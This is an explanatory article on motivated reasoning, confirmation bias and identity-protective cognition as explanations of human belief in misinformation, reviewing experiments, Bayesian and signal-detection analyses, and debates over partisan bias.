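# Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition in belief in misinformation

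## What are motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition?

Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition are biases in how people handle evidence. Psychologists use them to explain why people believe misinformation, which is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. People accept a false claim more readily when it fits what they already think or reflects well on a group they belong to, and they may also give it up less readily when someone corrects it. Researchers have looked for these biases in opinions on topics ranging from capital punishment to veganism, but most of the data on false news come from the United States, where the groups studied are nearly always Democrats and Republicans.

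A made-up news story helps to tell the three apart. For *Lazy, not biased*, the psychologists Pennycook and Rand showed about 800 online workers thirty headlines in January 2017, half real and half invented, laid out like Facebook posts. One of the invented ones was "Pennsylvania Federal Court Grants Legal Authority to REMOVE TRUMP After Russian Meddling". Suppose Anna, a Democrat, and Paul, a Republican, both scroll past it, and Anna thinks it is probably true while Paul thinks it is rubbish.

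Paul is right, though possibly for a bad reason. The court story is congenial to Anna, meaning that it fits her views and her side, and uncongenial to Paul. Another invented headline in the set said that Hillary Clinton was drunk on election night and got physical with two of her own campaign staff, and Paul and Anna could easily swap positions on that one.

Anna may believe the story because she would love to see Trump removed, and that wish leads her to look for reasons to think it true. This is **motivated reasoning**, in which a person's reasoning is steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only by a wish to be right. Or she may already believe that Trump is in deep legal trouble over Russia, and read the headline as one more sign of it. This is **confirmation bias**, which means seeking, reading or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.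 It does not require a wish for the belief to be true. A Democrat who feels sure that her party will lose the next election may read every poll that way, even though she dreads losing. Or perhaps everyone Anna cares about despises Trump, and doubting the story would put her at odds with them. This is **identity-protective cognition**, a form of motivated reasoning whose aim is to keep a person's beliefs in line with those of a group she belongs to.

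### Where the ideas came from

Confirmation bias is the oldest of the three ideas and is not specific to politics. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it by writing down triples of their own. He told them whether each triple followed the rule, and asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

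One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. She got a yes every time and announced that the rule was to start with any number and keep adding two. Wason's rule was actually any three numbers in increasing order. All her triples fitted both rules, so the yeses couldn't show her which was right. If she had tried a triple that broke her own rule, such as 2 6 8, the yes would have shown her that her rule was wrong.

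Six of the 29 got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried an average of eight triples before their first announcement, while the 22 who were wrong had tried fewer than four. Of those 22, 15 had not written down a single triple that clashed with their own guesses. Three students, when told they were wrong, announced the same rule in different words, which Wason compared to blaming a failed spell on its wording.

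Wason allowed that some students may have taken the task for the usual kind of number puzzle, with only one possible answer. Ten of the thirteen who announced a single wrong rule got it right on the next try, so being told "no" was often enough to correct them. In ordinary life, as he pointed out, nobody is there to tell people they are wrong. The phrase "confirmation bias" does not appear in his paper, but psychologists still use the task. No student had any stake in the numbers going up in twos, which suggests that people can fail to test a belief without wanting it to be true.

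Psychologists disagreed for years about whether people's desires also affect what they believe. Early researchers assumed that people believe what suits them. In the 1970s, critics replied that every experiment on the subject could be explained without motivation. For example, a person who credits herself with a success may simply find that conclusion more plausible, given what she already believes about herself. Some theorists concluded that the dispute could not be resolved.

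Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that a wish influences reasoning through ordinary mental processes, by affecting which memories, rules and standards a person uses to answer a question. She distinguished two kinds of motive. A person with an accuracy motive wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional motive wants a particular answer.

Accuracy motives mostly improve reasoning. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, and people under time pressure relied on them more. Telling people that they would have to justify their judgements made a difference only if they heard it before they saw the information, which suggests that it changed how they took the information in and not just how they talked about it afterwards. But an accuracy motive does little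 for people who know no better way to reason, and it occasionally makes judgements worse because people put more effort into a faulty method.

Directional motives also have limits. In Kunda's account, people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can find evidence to support it. A student who wants to think she will do well at university recalls her past successes more easily than her failures, and doesn't notice that she has searched her memory selectively. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a term she borrowed from other psychologists. Anna can believe the court story because she remembers plenty of real news about Russia and the election. But she could not believe that Trump had already left office, however much she might like to, because he was on television every night.

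The idea of identity-protective cognition grew out of attempts to explain why American surveys repeatedly found that white men worry less than women and minorities about hazards as varied as pollution, handguns, blood transfusions and red meat. Education did not explain the difference, since the gap between men and women appeared even among scientists who assess risks for a living. The idea that women worry more because they look after others did not explain it either, since African-American men gave answers much like women's. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed that people accept or dismiss reports of danger in ways that protect their standing in groups that share their values.

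In Kahan and colleagues' study of 1,800 people, race and gender affected how risky people found things only in combination with certain outlooks. The fearless white men were those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, and they were most sceptical of claims that an activity central to the roles they value was dangerous. Kahan and colleagues added that other groups, including egalitarian white men, have sensitivities of their own. One weakness of the study as evidence for a motive is that the researchers measured people's outlooks but did not alter them, so the threat to identity is their explanation of the pattern and not something they observed.

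Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has since become closely associated with the idea. His 2017 survey of the evidence, *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, extends it to misinformation. He argues that when positions on a factual question have become a mark of group loyalty, people more readily accept false claims that support their group's side.

### Searching, interpreting, remembering

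Any of these biases can affect what people see, how they judge it, and what they remember. Anna may follow only people who dislike Trump and so never see a correction of the court story. She may see the correction but look for flaws in it, though she accepted the story without scrutiny. Or she may accept the correction but, months later, remember only the story.

The evidence for these stages is uneven. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed it in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and found it weakest for memory. An analysis pooling many older experiments showed that people remember information better when it fits their views, but the effect was small and varied widely between studies. People also generally prefer to read things that agree with them, though this preference varies a lot too.

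One problem with motivated reasoning as a theory is that its predictions are unclear. A partisan may read the other side's news to monitor her opponents, or remember an awkward fact about her own candidate to prepare an answer to it. If both seeking and avoiding unwelcome information can count as motivated, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

The evidence is stronger for bias in interpretation, which researchers have studied most. People rate the same sort of evidence as better when they like its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two ways this could work, which can occur together. People may change their standards, as when a voter compares a politician she dislikes with how politicians ought to behave, but compares one she likes with how other politicians actually behave. They may also change how much effort they make, accepting a congenial claim without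 checking it and going over an uncongenial one line by line.

Researchers also disagree about how a person revises her belief after weighing the evidence. Some experimenters report that people revise more in response to good news than to bad. Critics attribute this to a statistical artefact of the experiments' design, and some theorists think a person's wishes can't affect the revision itself, so any bias must enter earlier, when she weighs the evidence. Treating weighing and revising as separate quantities makes that argument easier to follow.

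### Bayes' rule, with and without a bias

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person changes her mind. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence, written here as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds she should give the claim after seeing the evidence.

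Say Anna gives the court story odds of 4 to 1, meaning that she thinks it 80% likely to be true. Then she reads a correction from a fact-checking site. Fact-checkers make mistakes, but suppose such a correction is four times as likely to appear if the story is false as if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4. Multiplying 4/1 by 1/4 gives 1, or even odds, so Anna should now think the story 50% likely to be true.

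Suppose instead that she tells herself fact-checkers always protect the powerful, and gives the correction only half its force, a ratio of 1 to 2. Her odds, which were 4 to 1, fall only to 2 to 1. She still thinks the story is probably true, and she may well feel that she has listened to both sides.

| Reader | Prior odds | Ratio given to the correction | Posterior odds | Chance the story is true |
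|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, full weight | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Anna, half weight | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Anna, no weight | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Paul, full weight | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 16 | 6% |

Paul's row shows that two people can disagree after reading the same thing without either of them being biased. He and the first Anna treat the correction in exactly the same way, but they still end up far apart because they started far apart.

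The size of the bias affects how quickly Anna changes her mind, and whether she does at all. If several corrections arrive from independent sources, the unbiased Anna needs three of them to get from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 16. The Anna who gives each one half its force needs six, and the Anna who gives them no weight never moves. Kahan makes the same point in a post on his research project's website, *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*. He writes that a person who lets her prior alone decide how much weight new evidence gets will never change her mind, while one who also uses proper criteria will approach the truth, but more slowly.

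### Two ways to bend the ratio

Bayes' rule doesn't specify how a person should work out the likelihood ratio. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) distinguishes the biases by what determines the ratio she uses. A person who wants only the truth works it out from criteria that don't depend on what she already believes. In confirmation bias, she adjusts it to fit her prior. In Kahan's example, the US National Academy of Sciences reports that humans are warming the climate, and a man who is sure they aren't therefore concludes that its members know nothing about the subject. In identity-protective cognition, which Kahan calls "politically motivated reasoning" when the question is political, a person adjusts the ratio to fit her group's position.

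Confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition look nearly the same from the outside. Anna's group dislikes Trump, and over the years she has come to hold unfavourable beliefs about him. She also gives extra weight to stories that harm him. If this were confirmation bias, her existing beliefs would be causing her to weigh the stories this way. In Kahan's account, her loyalty to the group causes both the beliefs and the weighting, rather than one causing the other.

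Kahan thinks identity-protective cognition can be sensible for the individual. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or the law, but an opinion her friends reject may lose her their respect.

Confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition lead to different judgments when something changes what a piece of evidence means for a person's group but not the person's prior beliefs. Kahan and other colleagues tested this in 2015 with geoengineering, a technological fix for global warming that would make limits on emissions less necessary. People with strong pro-market values, who tend to doubt climate change, rated the evidence for it as much stronger after reading about geoengineering. People with anti-market values found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter emission limits.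 If people had been weighing the evidence to fit their prior beliefs, the extra reading should have made no difference.

New issues, on which people have no prior opinion, also help distinguish confirmation bias from identity-protective cognition. Suppose that, when most Americans had barely heard of nanotechnology, two people thought the odds that it was dangerous were even, and both read a report that should move them to 2 to 1. Under confirmation bias, neither has an existing belief that would distort their reading of the report, so both should end at about 2 to 1, whatever their politics. Under identity-protective cognition, their readings can still be distorted, because each person's group already has a general attitude to technology and its risks. The member of the wary group might move to 4 to 1 while the other stays at even odds, so two people who began in agreement now disagree.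 Experiments found a split of this kind, with people who had read about nanotechnology dividing along the lines of their values more than people who had not.

This is probably Kahan's best argument that group membership affects people's judgments in a way their prior beliefs can't explain, but it isn't airtight. Someone who has never heard of nanotechnology may still have a view about whether new technologies usually turn out well, and that is also a prior, though a vaguer one. Similarly, Anna had no opinion about the court ruling before she saw the headline, but she had plenty of opinions about Trump. Telling a motive from a prior belief is harder than the arithmetic suggests, and much of the disagreement in this field is about how to do it.

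### The rival account: people do not stop to think

Pennycook and Rand doubt that any of these biases is the main reason people believe false news. They think people believe it mostly because they don't think hard enough about it. They start from the common division of thinking into a fast, intuitive kind and a slow, deliberate kind, which people avoid when they can, and they illustrate the difference with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, and about 65% of people in one study gave that answer, but a quick check shows that the ball costs five cents. In their view, a false headline can similarly seem right until people stop to think about it.

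Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, attribute poor judgement of news to a lack of careful reasoning, a lack of relevant knowledge, and reliance on shortcuts such as whether a story feels familiar. They use the word "inattention" mainly to explain why people share false stories. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on whether people judged it accurate, but little effect on whether they said they would share it. So a person may share a story that she would have recognised as false if she had considered whether it was true. "Inattention account" is a convenient label for both explanations, but failing to reason about a story and failing to consider its truth before sharing it are different lapses.

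Pennycook and Rand agree that, overall, people are more likely to believe news that suits their politics, but they deny that partisanship is the main reason people believe misinformation. According to *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?*, other researchers have reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data and argued that they underestimated the influence of partisanship.

The two sides disagree most sharply about what would happen if Anna stopped to think. On the inattention account, she would probably notice that no federal court in Pennsylvania has the power to remove a president, and she would drop her belief just as people drop the ten-cent answer when they think again about the price of the ball. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* sums up the strongest version of the motivated account as the view that people reason more like lawyers than scientists. On that view,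 an extra minute's thought would only help Anna build a better case for the story.

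## How much do people's politics change which stories they judge true?

Pennycook and Rand and their critics disagree about how much partisanship matters partly because they measure it differently.

### The headline task

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which researchers show people real headlines, usually equal numbers of true and false ones, and ask whether each is true. The false headlines generally come from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and the true ones from mainstream news outlets. To study political bias, researchers first ask other people to rate which side each headline favours.

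Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, collected headlines from September 2020 to March 2021. They dropped any that quoted somebody, because a reader might not know whether to judge if the quotation was true or if the person had said it. They had 120 liberals and 120 conservatives rate 120 headlines on a scale from very pro-Democrat to very pro-Republican, and kept only those that both groups placed clearly on the same side. The final set had 60 headlines, 15 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. A pro-Democrat headline counts as congenial for a Democrat and uncongenial for a Republican.

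Scoring people by how many headlines they judge correctly can mislead, because a person who calls every headline false will get all the false ones right. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which training appeared to help people spot false news, but had in fact made them more inclined to call any headline false.

### Ability and threshold

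Signal detection theory, which engineers developed to describe how radar operators tell a faint echo from noise, separates these two things. Applied to news, it assumes that each headline seems more or less true to a reader. True headlines seem truer on average, but the two kinds overlap, so some false headlines seem more plausible than some true ones. The reader sets a threshold and judges every headline above it true. Wherever she sets it, she will probably accept some false headlines (false alarms) and reject some true ones (misses).

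The calculation requires only H, the share of true headlines she calls true, and FA, the share of false headlines she calls true.

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 0.5 lies in the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, while z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Truth sensitivity, d′, is how well a person tells true headlines from false ones. It is the distance between the average true headline and the average false one as she perceives them, and it is 0 if she is guessing. The acceptance threshold, c, is how true a headline must seem before she calls it true. When c is 0, she is as likely to reject a true headline as to accept a false one. It is negative if she accepts headlines easily and positive if she is hard to convince.

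Suppose Anna, the Democrat who believed the court story, judges 40 headlines. Half favor Democrats and half favor Republicans, and each half has ten true headlines and ten false ones. She accepts eight of the true pro-Democrat headlines and five of the false ones, but five of the true pro-Republican headlines and two of the false ones. Paul judges the same headlines. He treats both parties alike but isn't very good at telling true headlines from false ones. For each party, he accepts six of the true headlines and four of the false ones.

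| Reader and headlines | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, congenial | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Anna, uncongenial | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.84 | 0.84 | +0.42 |
| Paul, both kinds | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 0 |

Anna is equally good at telling true from false whichever party a headline favours, but she has a higher threshold for judging uncongenial headlines true. Gawronski and colleagues define partisan bias as the threshold for uncongenial headlines minus the threshold for congenial ones, which is 0.84 for Anna and 0 for Paul. Although Anna is biased by this measure and Paul is not, she judges 26 headlines correctly and he judges 24.

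Her bias hardly affects how many mistakes she makes, but it does affect which ones. If she had the same truth sensitivity but used a threshold of 0 for every story, she would get about 66% right instead of 65%. Ten of her 14 mistakes favour the Democrats, because she either believed a false story that suited them or rejected a true one that didn't. The bias could matter more outside the laboratory, where she probably sees more congenial stories than uncongenial ones. If four out of five stories in her feed suited her, she would believe 44% of the false ones, compared with 35% in the experiment.

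Anna's numbers would be the same whether she demands less proof of congenial stories, as the word "threshold" suggests, or finds every congenial headline, true or false, more plausible. She might find them more plausible because she wants them to be true, or because she starts with a higher prior for stories that make Republicans look bad. Partisan bias in this technical sense is therefore a pattern in people's answers that could have any of these causes.

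### The same data, two conclusions

Batailler and colleagues (2022) applied these formulas to the data from Pennycook and Rand's *Lazy, not biased*. People who did well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem had higher truth sensitivity, as Pennycook and Rand had argued. But people had a much lower threshold for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones, and their puzzle scores were unrelated to the size of that gap.

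Pennycook and Rand had tested for bias differently. They reasoned that if partisanship makes people fall for false news, people should be worse at telling true from false when the news suits their politics. They found that people were, if anything, slightly better at it, which is why they play down partisanship. Anna shows no bias on that test, since her d′ is the same for both kinds of headline.

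This disagreement is partly about words, since Pennycook and Rand don't count a general readiness to believe news that suits one's politics as partisan bias. Gawronski and colleagues' definition seems closer to what most people mean by bias, which is favouring one side. But Pennycook and Rand have a point, because a reader like Anna believes hardly more false stories in total than an even-handed reader of the same ability, though her errors favour her own side.

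### What the pooled experiments found

Sultan and colleagues pooled the raw answers from 31 experiments in the United States, with 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people. The analysis left out people who identified with neither main party. On average, people judged 68% of the headlines correctly, and they were no more likely to accept false headlines than to reject true ones.

The more a headline favoured people's own party, the more likely they were to call it true, whether or not it was. The effect on the threshold was β = 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37), where β is the size of the shift in the statistical model. The effect on truth sensitivity was 0.10 (−0.01 to 0.20), which is too uncertain to count as a difference. Across many experiments, Americans behaved roughly like Anna in the example, but with a less extreme bias.

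Familiarity might explain some of this. Six of the experiments also asked people whether they had seen each headline before, and people were far more likely to judge familiar headlines true (β = 1.03 in a separate analysis). Since people tend to see more news that suits their side, Sultan and colleagues warn that the effect of politics could partly or even wholly come from familiarity. Gawronski and colleagues matched their pro-Democrat and pro-Republican headlines for familiarity, which should limit the problem, but still found a large partisan bias.

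Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, covered far more people, 194,438 in 40 countries. Many of the articles they collected reported only average ratings, so they used simpler measures than d′ and c. In their raw data, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the average rating was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news. They call the difference of 0.24 discernment, which is much the same idea as truth sensitivity. Ratings were off by 0.40 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so people were slightly too sceptical overall.

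Only 14 of the 67 articles compared congenial with uncongenial headlines, so Pfänder and Altay's findings about politics rest on much less evidence than the 40 countries suggest. Politics had almost no effect on discernment (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero) but a large effect on scepticism, which was 0.78 standard deviations higher for uncongenial news. Sultan and colleagues used different measures and found a very similar result.

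### Too trusting, or too doubtful?

Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too sceptical of news they don't like but not especially gullible about news they like. On their scale of scepticism, a perfectly balanced reader would score 0 and a gullible one would score below 0. People scored +0.58 on uncongenial news and −0.20 on congenial news, and the latter score was not significantly different from 0.

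The data from the last of Gawronski and colleagues' four experiments are lopsided in the same way. The average threshold was −0.23 for congenial headlines and +0.57 for uncongenial ones, while truth sensitivity was about the same for both, at 0.58 and 0.55. Working backwards from those averages gives roughly these rates:

| Headline | Share that a typical participant would call true |
|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 70% |
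| Congenial and false | 48% |
| Uncongenial and true | 38% |
| Uncongenial and false | 20% |

People were more likely to believe a false story that suited them than a true story that didn't.

This makes "susceptibility to misinformation" a poor name for the effect of partisan bias. As Pfänder and Altay point out, most of the news people see is true, so doubting true news may do more damage to their beliefs than accepting false news. If someone with the rates in the table reads 100 congenial and 100 uncongenial stories, and 95 of each hundred are true, she will dismiss nearly 60 true stories from the other side and believe two or three false ones from her own. Both the 95 and the assumption that people doubt news as much at home as in an experiment are guesses, but the dismissed true stories would still outnumber the believed false ones if either guess were fairly far off.

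The evidence that people treat congenial and uncongenial news differently is stronger than the evidence that they are not gullible about congenial news. The interval around the −0.20 estimate ran from −0.42 to 0.01, so the data are quite compatible with mild gullibility. Whether people appear gullible also depends on which headlines researchers choose. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already attracted suspicion, and some of these are easy to doubt. Three papers instead took headlines from news outlets as they appeared, and fact-checkers or the researchers judged them soon afterwards. The 10,170 people in those studies, all American, were worse at telling true from false and erred on the side of belief. Studies that showed a picture and an introductory sentence with the headline also found more scepticism than studies that showed only the text.

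All of this could raise or lower both thresholds together, but it would be unlikely to remove the gap between them. It seems safe to say that people accept news that suits their politics more easily than news that doesn't, and that how much of this is credulity and how much is undue doubt depends on the news.

### Believing and sharing

Gawronski and colleagues ran their four experiments with 2,423 American Democrats and Republicans recruited online. They showed the headlines without sources. In most earlier studies, the false headlines appeared with the names of dubious websites and the true ones with the names of well-known outlets, so participants may have been judging the source rather than the story.

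In the first experiment, half of the 373 participants said whether each headline was true, and the other half said whether they would consider sharing it online. The first group could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well. In the second group, whether a headline was true made no detectable difference to people's willingness to share it. Partisan bias was about equally large in both groups. People were choosier about what they would share than about what they would believe.

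The inattention account predicts this gap between believing and sharing. It also predicts that asking people to consider whether a headline is true just before they decide whether to share it should help a good deal. Gawronski and colleagues tried this in their fourth experiment, with 569 people. Half judged whether each headline was true and then immediately said whether they would share it. The others answered only the sharing question.

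| | d′, congenial | d′, uncongenial | c, congenial | c, uncongenial | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging truth | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.23 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Sharing, with no question about truth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| Sharing, just after judging truth | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.48 |

Asking people about truth first helped, but mostly by making them share less. By a rough calculation from these averages, people who had not considered truth would share about 38% of congenial headlines and 12% of uncongenial ones, compared with about 16% and 7% for people who had just considered it. Because they cut back most on congenial headlines, partisan bias in sharing fell by nearly half, which Gawronski and colleagues had not expected. Truth sensitivity in sharing barely rose. These people had judged each headline seconds earlier, far more accurately than chance, but they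 made little use of those judgments in deciding what to share.

Inattention can't explain that. Gawronski and colleagues think people share stories for other reasons too, such as showing which side they are on. One limitation is that nobody actually shared anything, though earlier research found that people who say in surveys that they would share political news tend to do so on social media.

### Does stopping to think help?

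The second experiment tested the effect of thinking longer on 730 participants. Half gave their first reaction within seven seconds, and the other half were told to read carefully and took as long as they liked. Those who took their time were slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones, as the inattention account predicts, but there was no clear difference in partisan bias between the groups. So a little more thought would probably make Anna slightly more accurate about stories of every kind, but she would still favour the Democrats. She also wouldn't use the extra thought to favour her side more, at least in the minute or so that an online experiment allows.

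In the third experiment, the researchers looked for the cause of the bias by changing how people felt about themselves. Of 751 participants, half wrote about why their most important personal value mattered to them, and half wrote about a time they had failed to live up to it. If people protect their self-image by favouring news that suits their politics, those reminded of their failings should be more biased. If the bias comes from strong prior beliefs, the first group should be more biased, because people who feel sure of themselves should dismiss conflicting news more readily.

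The writing task changed people's confidence and how they felt about themselves, but partisan bias was the same in both groups. Prior beliefs and motives could both contribute to the bias, and the task's effects through each could have cancelled out. In a follow-up analysis, people who were more confident in their views showed more partisan bias when judging truth, which fits the explanation from prior beliefs. People who felt better about themselves showed slightly less bias, which fits the explanation from motives, though that link could easily be chance. Neither link establishes cause, and neither appeared in decisions about sharing.

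### Who is biased?

Some people are much more biased than others. Gawronski and colleagues calculated each person's partisan bias and truth sensitivity from half of the headlines, then used them to predict how many false stories that person would believe in the other half. Partisan bias was a good predictor of belief in false stories that suited the person's politics, with standardised coefficients of about 0.4, but truth sensitivity barely predicted it. The researchers concluded that partisan bias explains who falls for misinformation better than poor judgement does.

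Their own laboratory has since produced results that weaken this conclusion. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, repeated the analysis with new participants and added a third predictor, how readily a person accepts headlines in general. This was the strongest predictor of belief in false political stories. Truth sensitivity now mattered too, but whether it mattered more than partisan bias depended on which half of the headlines the researchers used to make the prediction.

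Hubeny and colleagues ran two studies, mainly to find out what sort of person is biased. In one, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines. In the other, 222 supporters and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines, most of them British, judged 80 statements about the vaccines, half of which favoured vaccination. The bias, which the researchers call myside bias, was 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines. So this kind of gap can appear even when the two sides are not American parties, or parties at all.

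Before seeing the headlines, participants completed 15 measures of personality and thinking style, including the Big Five traits, self-esteem, narcissism, intellectual humility, the need to belong and belief in conspiracies. Hubeny and colleagues expected ten of the 15 to correlate with the bias. If the bias protects people's self-image or their place in a group, it should be stronger in people who are anxious, have low self-esteem or badly need to belong. If it comes from firm prior beliefs, it should be stronger in people who are overconfident or opinionated and weaker in people who readily admit they might be wrong.

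None of the 15 measures was reliably linked to the bias in both studies. Some links that did appear were in the opposite direction from the one expected. In both studies, for example, people with a strong need to belong were slightly less biased, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's party or their opinion of the vaccines. Even "actively open-minded thinking", which some psychologists define partly as a disposition to avoid this bias, was not linked to less of it.

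Truth sensitivity was much easier to predict. In both studies, people who did well on the puzzles and people who scored high on open-minded thinking were better at telling true statements from false ones. People who tended to see conspiracies, or who found deep meaning in randomly generated sentences, were worse at it.

One possible explanation is that bias depends on the subject and not on the person, so someone may be very biased about vaccines and fair-minded about taxes. Another is that both theories are missing something. The studies were also fairly small, and 72 of the 301 people who finished the second one failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, so Hubeny and colleagues may have missed weak links. Personality questionnaires may also be a poor way to find the cause. Hubeny and other researchers have since tried putting people into teams at random, and the Association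 for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes those experiments.

### Are left and right equally biased?

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) is a meta-analysis of 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, in which people evaluated information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics. For example, an experimenter might show everyone the same policy and tell half of them that it came from the Democrats and the other half that it came from the Republicans. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether conservatives are more biased than liberals. The meta-analysis found that the correlation between how well the information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

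In *False Equivalence*, a reply in the same journal, Baron and Jost (2019) objected that this conclusion does not follow. Researchers had not designed the experiments to compare the two sides, and Baron and Jost argued that the choice of issues, procedures and materials made a difference hard to find. The worry is reasonable, because an experimenter who wants to demonstrate bias will probably pick issues on which both sides feel strongly, and those may be the issues on which the two sides behave alike.

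The headline experiments only partly meet this objection, since researchers choose the headlines too. But many of them include equally partisan headlines from each side, and in Sultan and colleagues' pooled data the effect of congeniality on the threshold did not credibly differ between Democrats and Republicans. *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, a later review by Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024), also describes favouritism towards one's own side as a robust tendency of partisans in general.

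In Sultan and colleagues' data, Republicans had clearly lower truth sensitivity than Democrats, meaning they were worse at telling true headlines from false ones (β = −0.42). They were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Italy. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, they gave a representative sample of 3,025 Italians six headlines each about vaccination, climate change or the war in Ukraine. People with right-wing, populist or conspiracist views were worse at telling the real headlines from the fake ones.

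A difference of this kind can be misleading, because equal bias can look like unequal ability when the headlines are unbalanced. In the extreme case where every true headline favours the Democrats and every false one favours the Republicans, Anna would accept 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones, giving her a d′ of 1.68. A Republican with the same ability and the same degree of bias would accept 50% of each, giving him a d′ of 0.

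Real sets of headlines may lean the same way, though less heavily. When Gawronski and colleagues screened their first collection, 32 false headlines that favoured Republicans passed, against 19 that favoured Democrats, so they discarded the surplus to get equal numbers. Sultan and colleagues' model accounted for whether each headline suited the reader's politics, which should have removed most of this problem from their estimate. They suggest the remaining gap may arise because Republicans see more news from unreliable websites, and because false stories more often support conservative positions. The Italian study may be more exposed to the problem, since its result could partly reflect bias if its fake headlines about vaccines and climate change appealed mainly to the right.

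## Do people believe the false stories they endorse, seek out and share?

In the experiments described so far, when Anna marks the court story as true, researchers count her as believing it. But she loses nothing by answering wrongly, and she may be answering as a football fan does when insisting that the referee was blind. Political scientists call this **expressive responding**, which means giving the answer that supports one's side without believing it. If many people do it, surveys overstate how many Americans hold false beliefs and how far the two parties disagree about facts.

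Partisan disagreements about facts can look very large. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) mentions a national survey from 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5% since 1980. More than 80% of strong Republicans said that it had fallen, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Under Bill Clinton, Republicans more often than Democrats failed to notice that the budget deficit had shrunk.

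*Partisan Bias in Surveys* describes several ways a wrong answer of this kind can arise. A strong Democrat who said in 1988 that unemployment had risen under Reagan may have believed it. She may have had no idea and inferred on the spot that a Republican president must have been bad for jobs. Or she may have known that unemployment had fallen but not wanted to give Reagan the credit.

### Paying for the right answer

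One way to test whether people believe the false claims they endorse is to give them a reason to put accuracy ahead of party loyalty. Prior and colleagues asked national samples of Americans about the economy in 2004 and 2008, including the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas. They offered a randomly chosen group $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. In 2008 a third group got no money but read a short appeal saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important.

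George W. Bush was president both times, so mistakes that made the economy look too good were usually congenial to Republicans, and mistakes that made it look too bad were congenial to Democrats. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of congenial mistakes minus the percentage of uncongenial ones, not as the gap between thresholds used in the headline experiments.

| Group | Congenial mistakes | Right answers | Uncongenial mistakes | Bias (points) |
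|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both years, no payment | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 |
| Both years, payment | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 |
| 2008, no payment | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
| 2008, payment | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |
| 2008, appeal only | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |

Payment nearly halved the bias, and the free appeal worked about as well. But the estimates are rough. The 5.4-point drop over the two years has a standard error of 2.6, so the true drop could be anywhere from near zero to about ten points.

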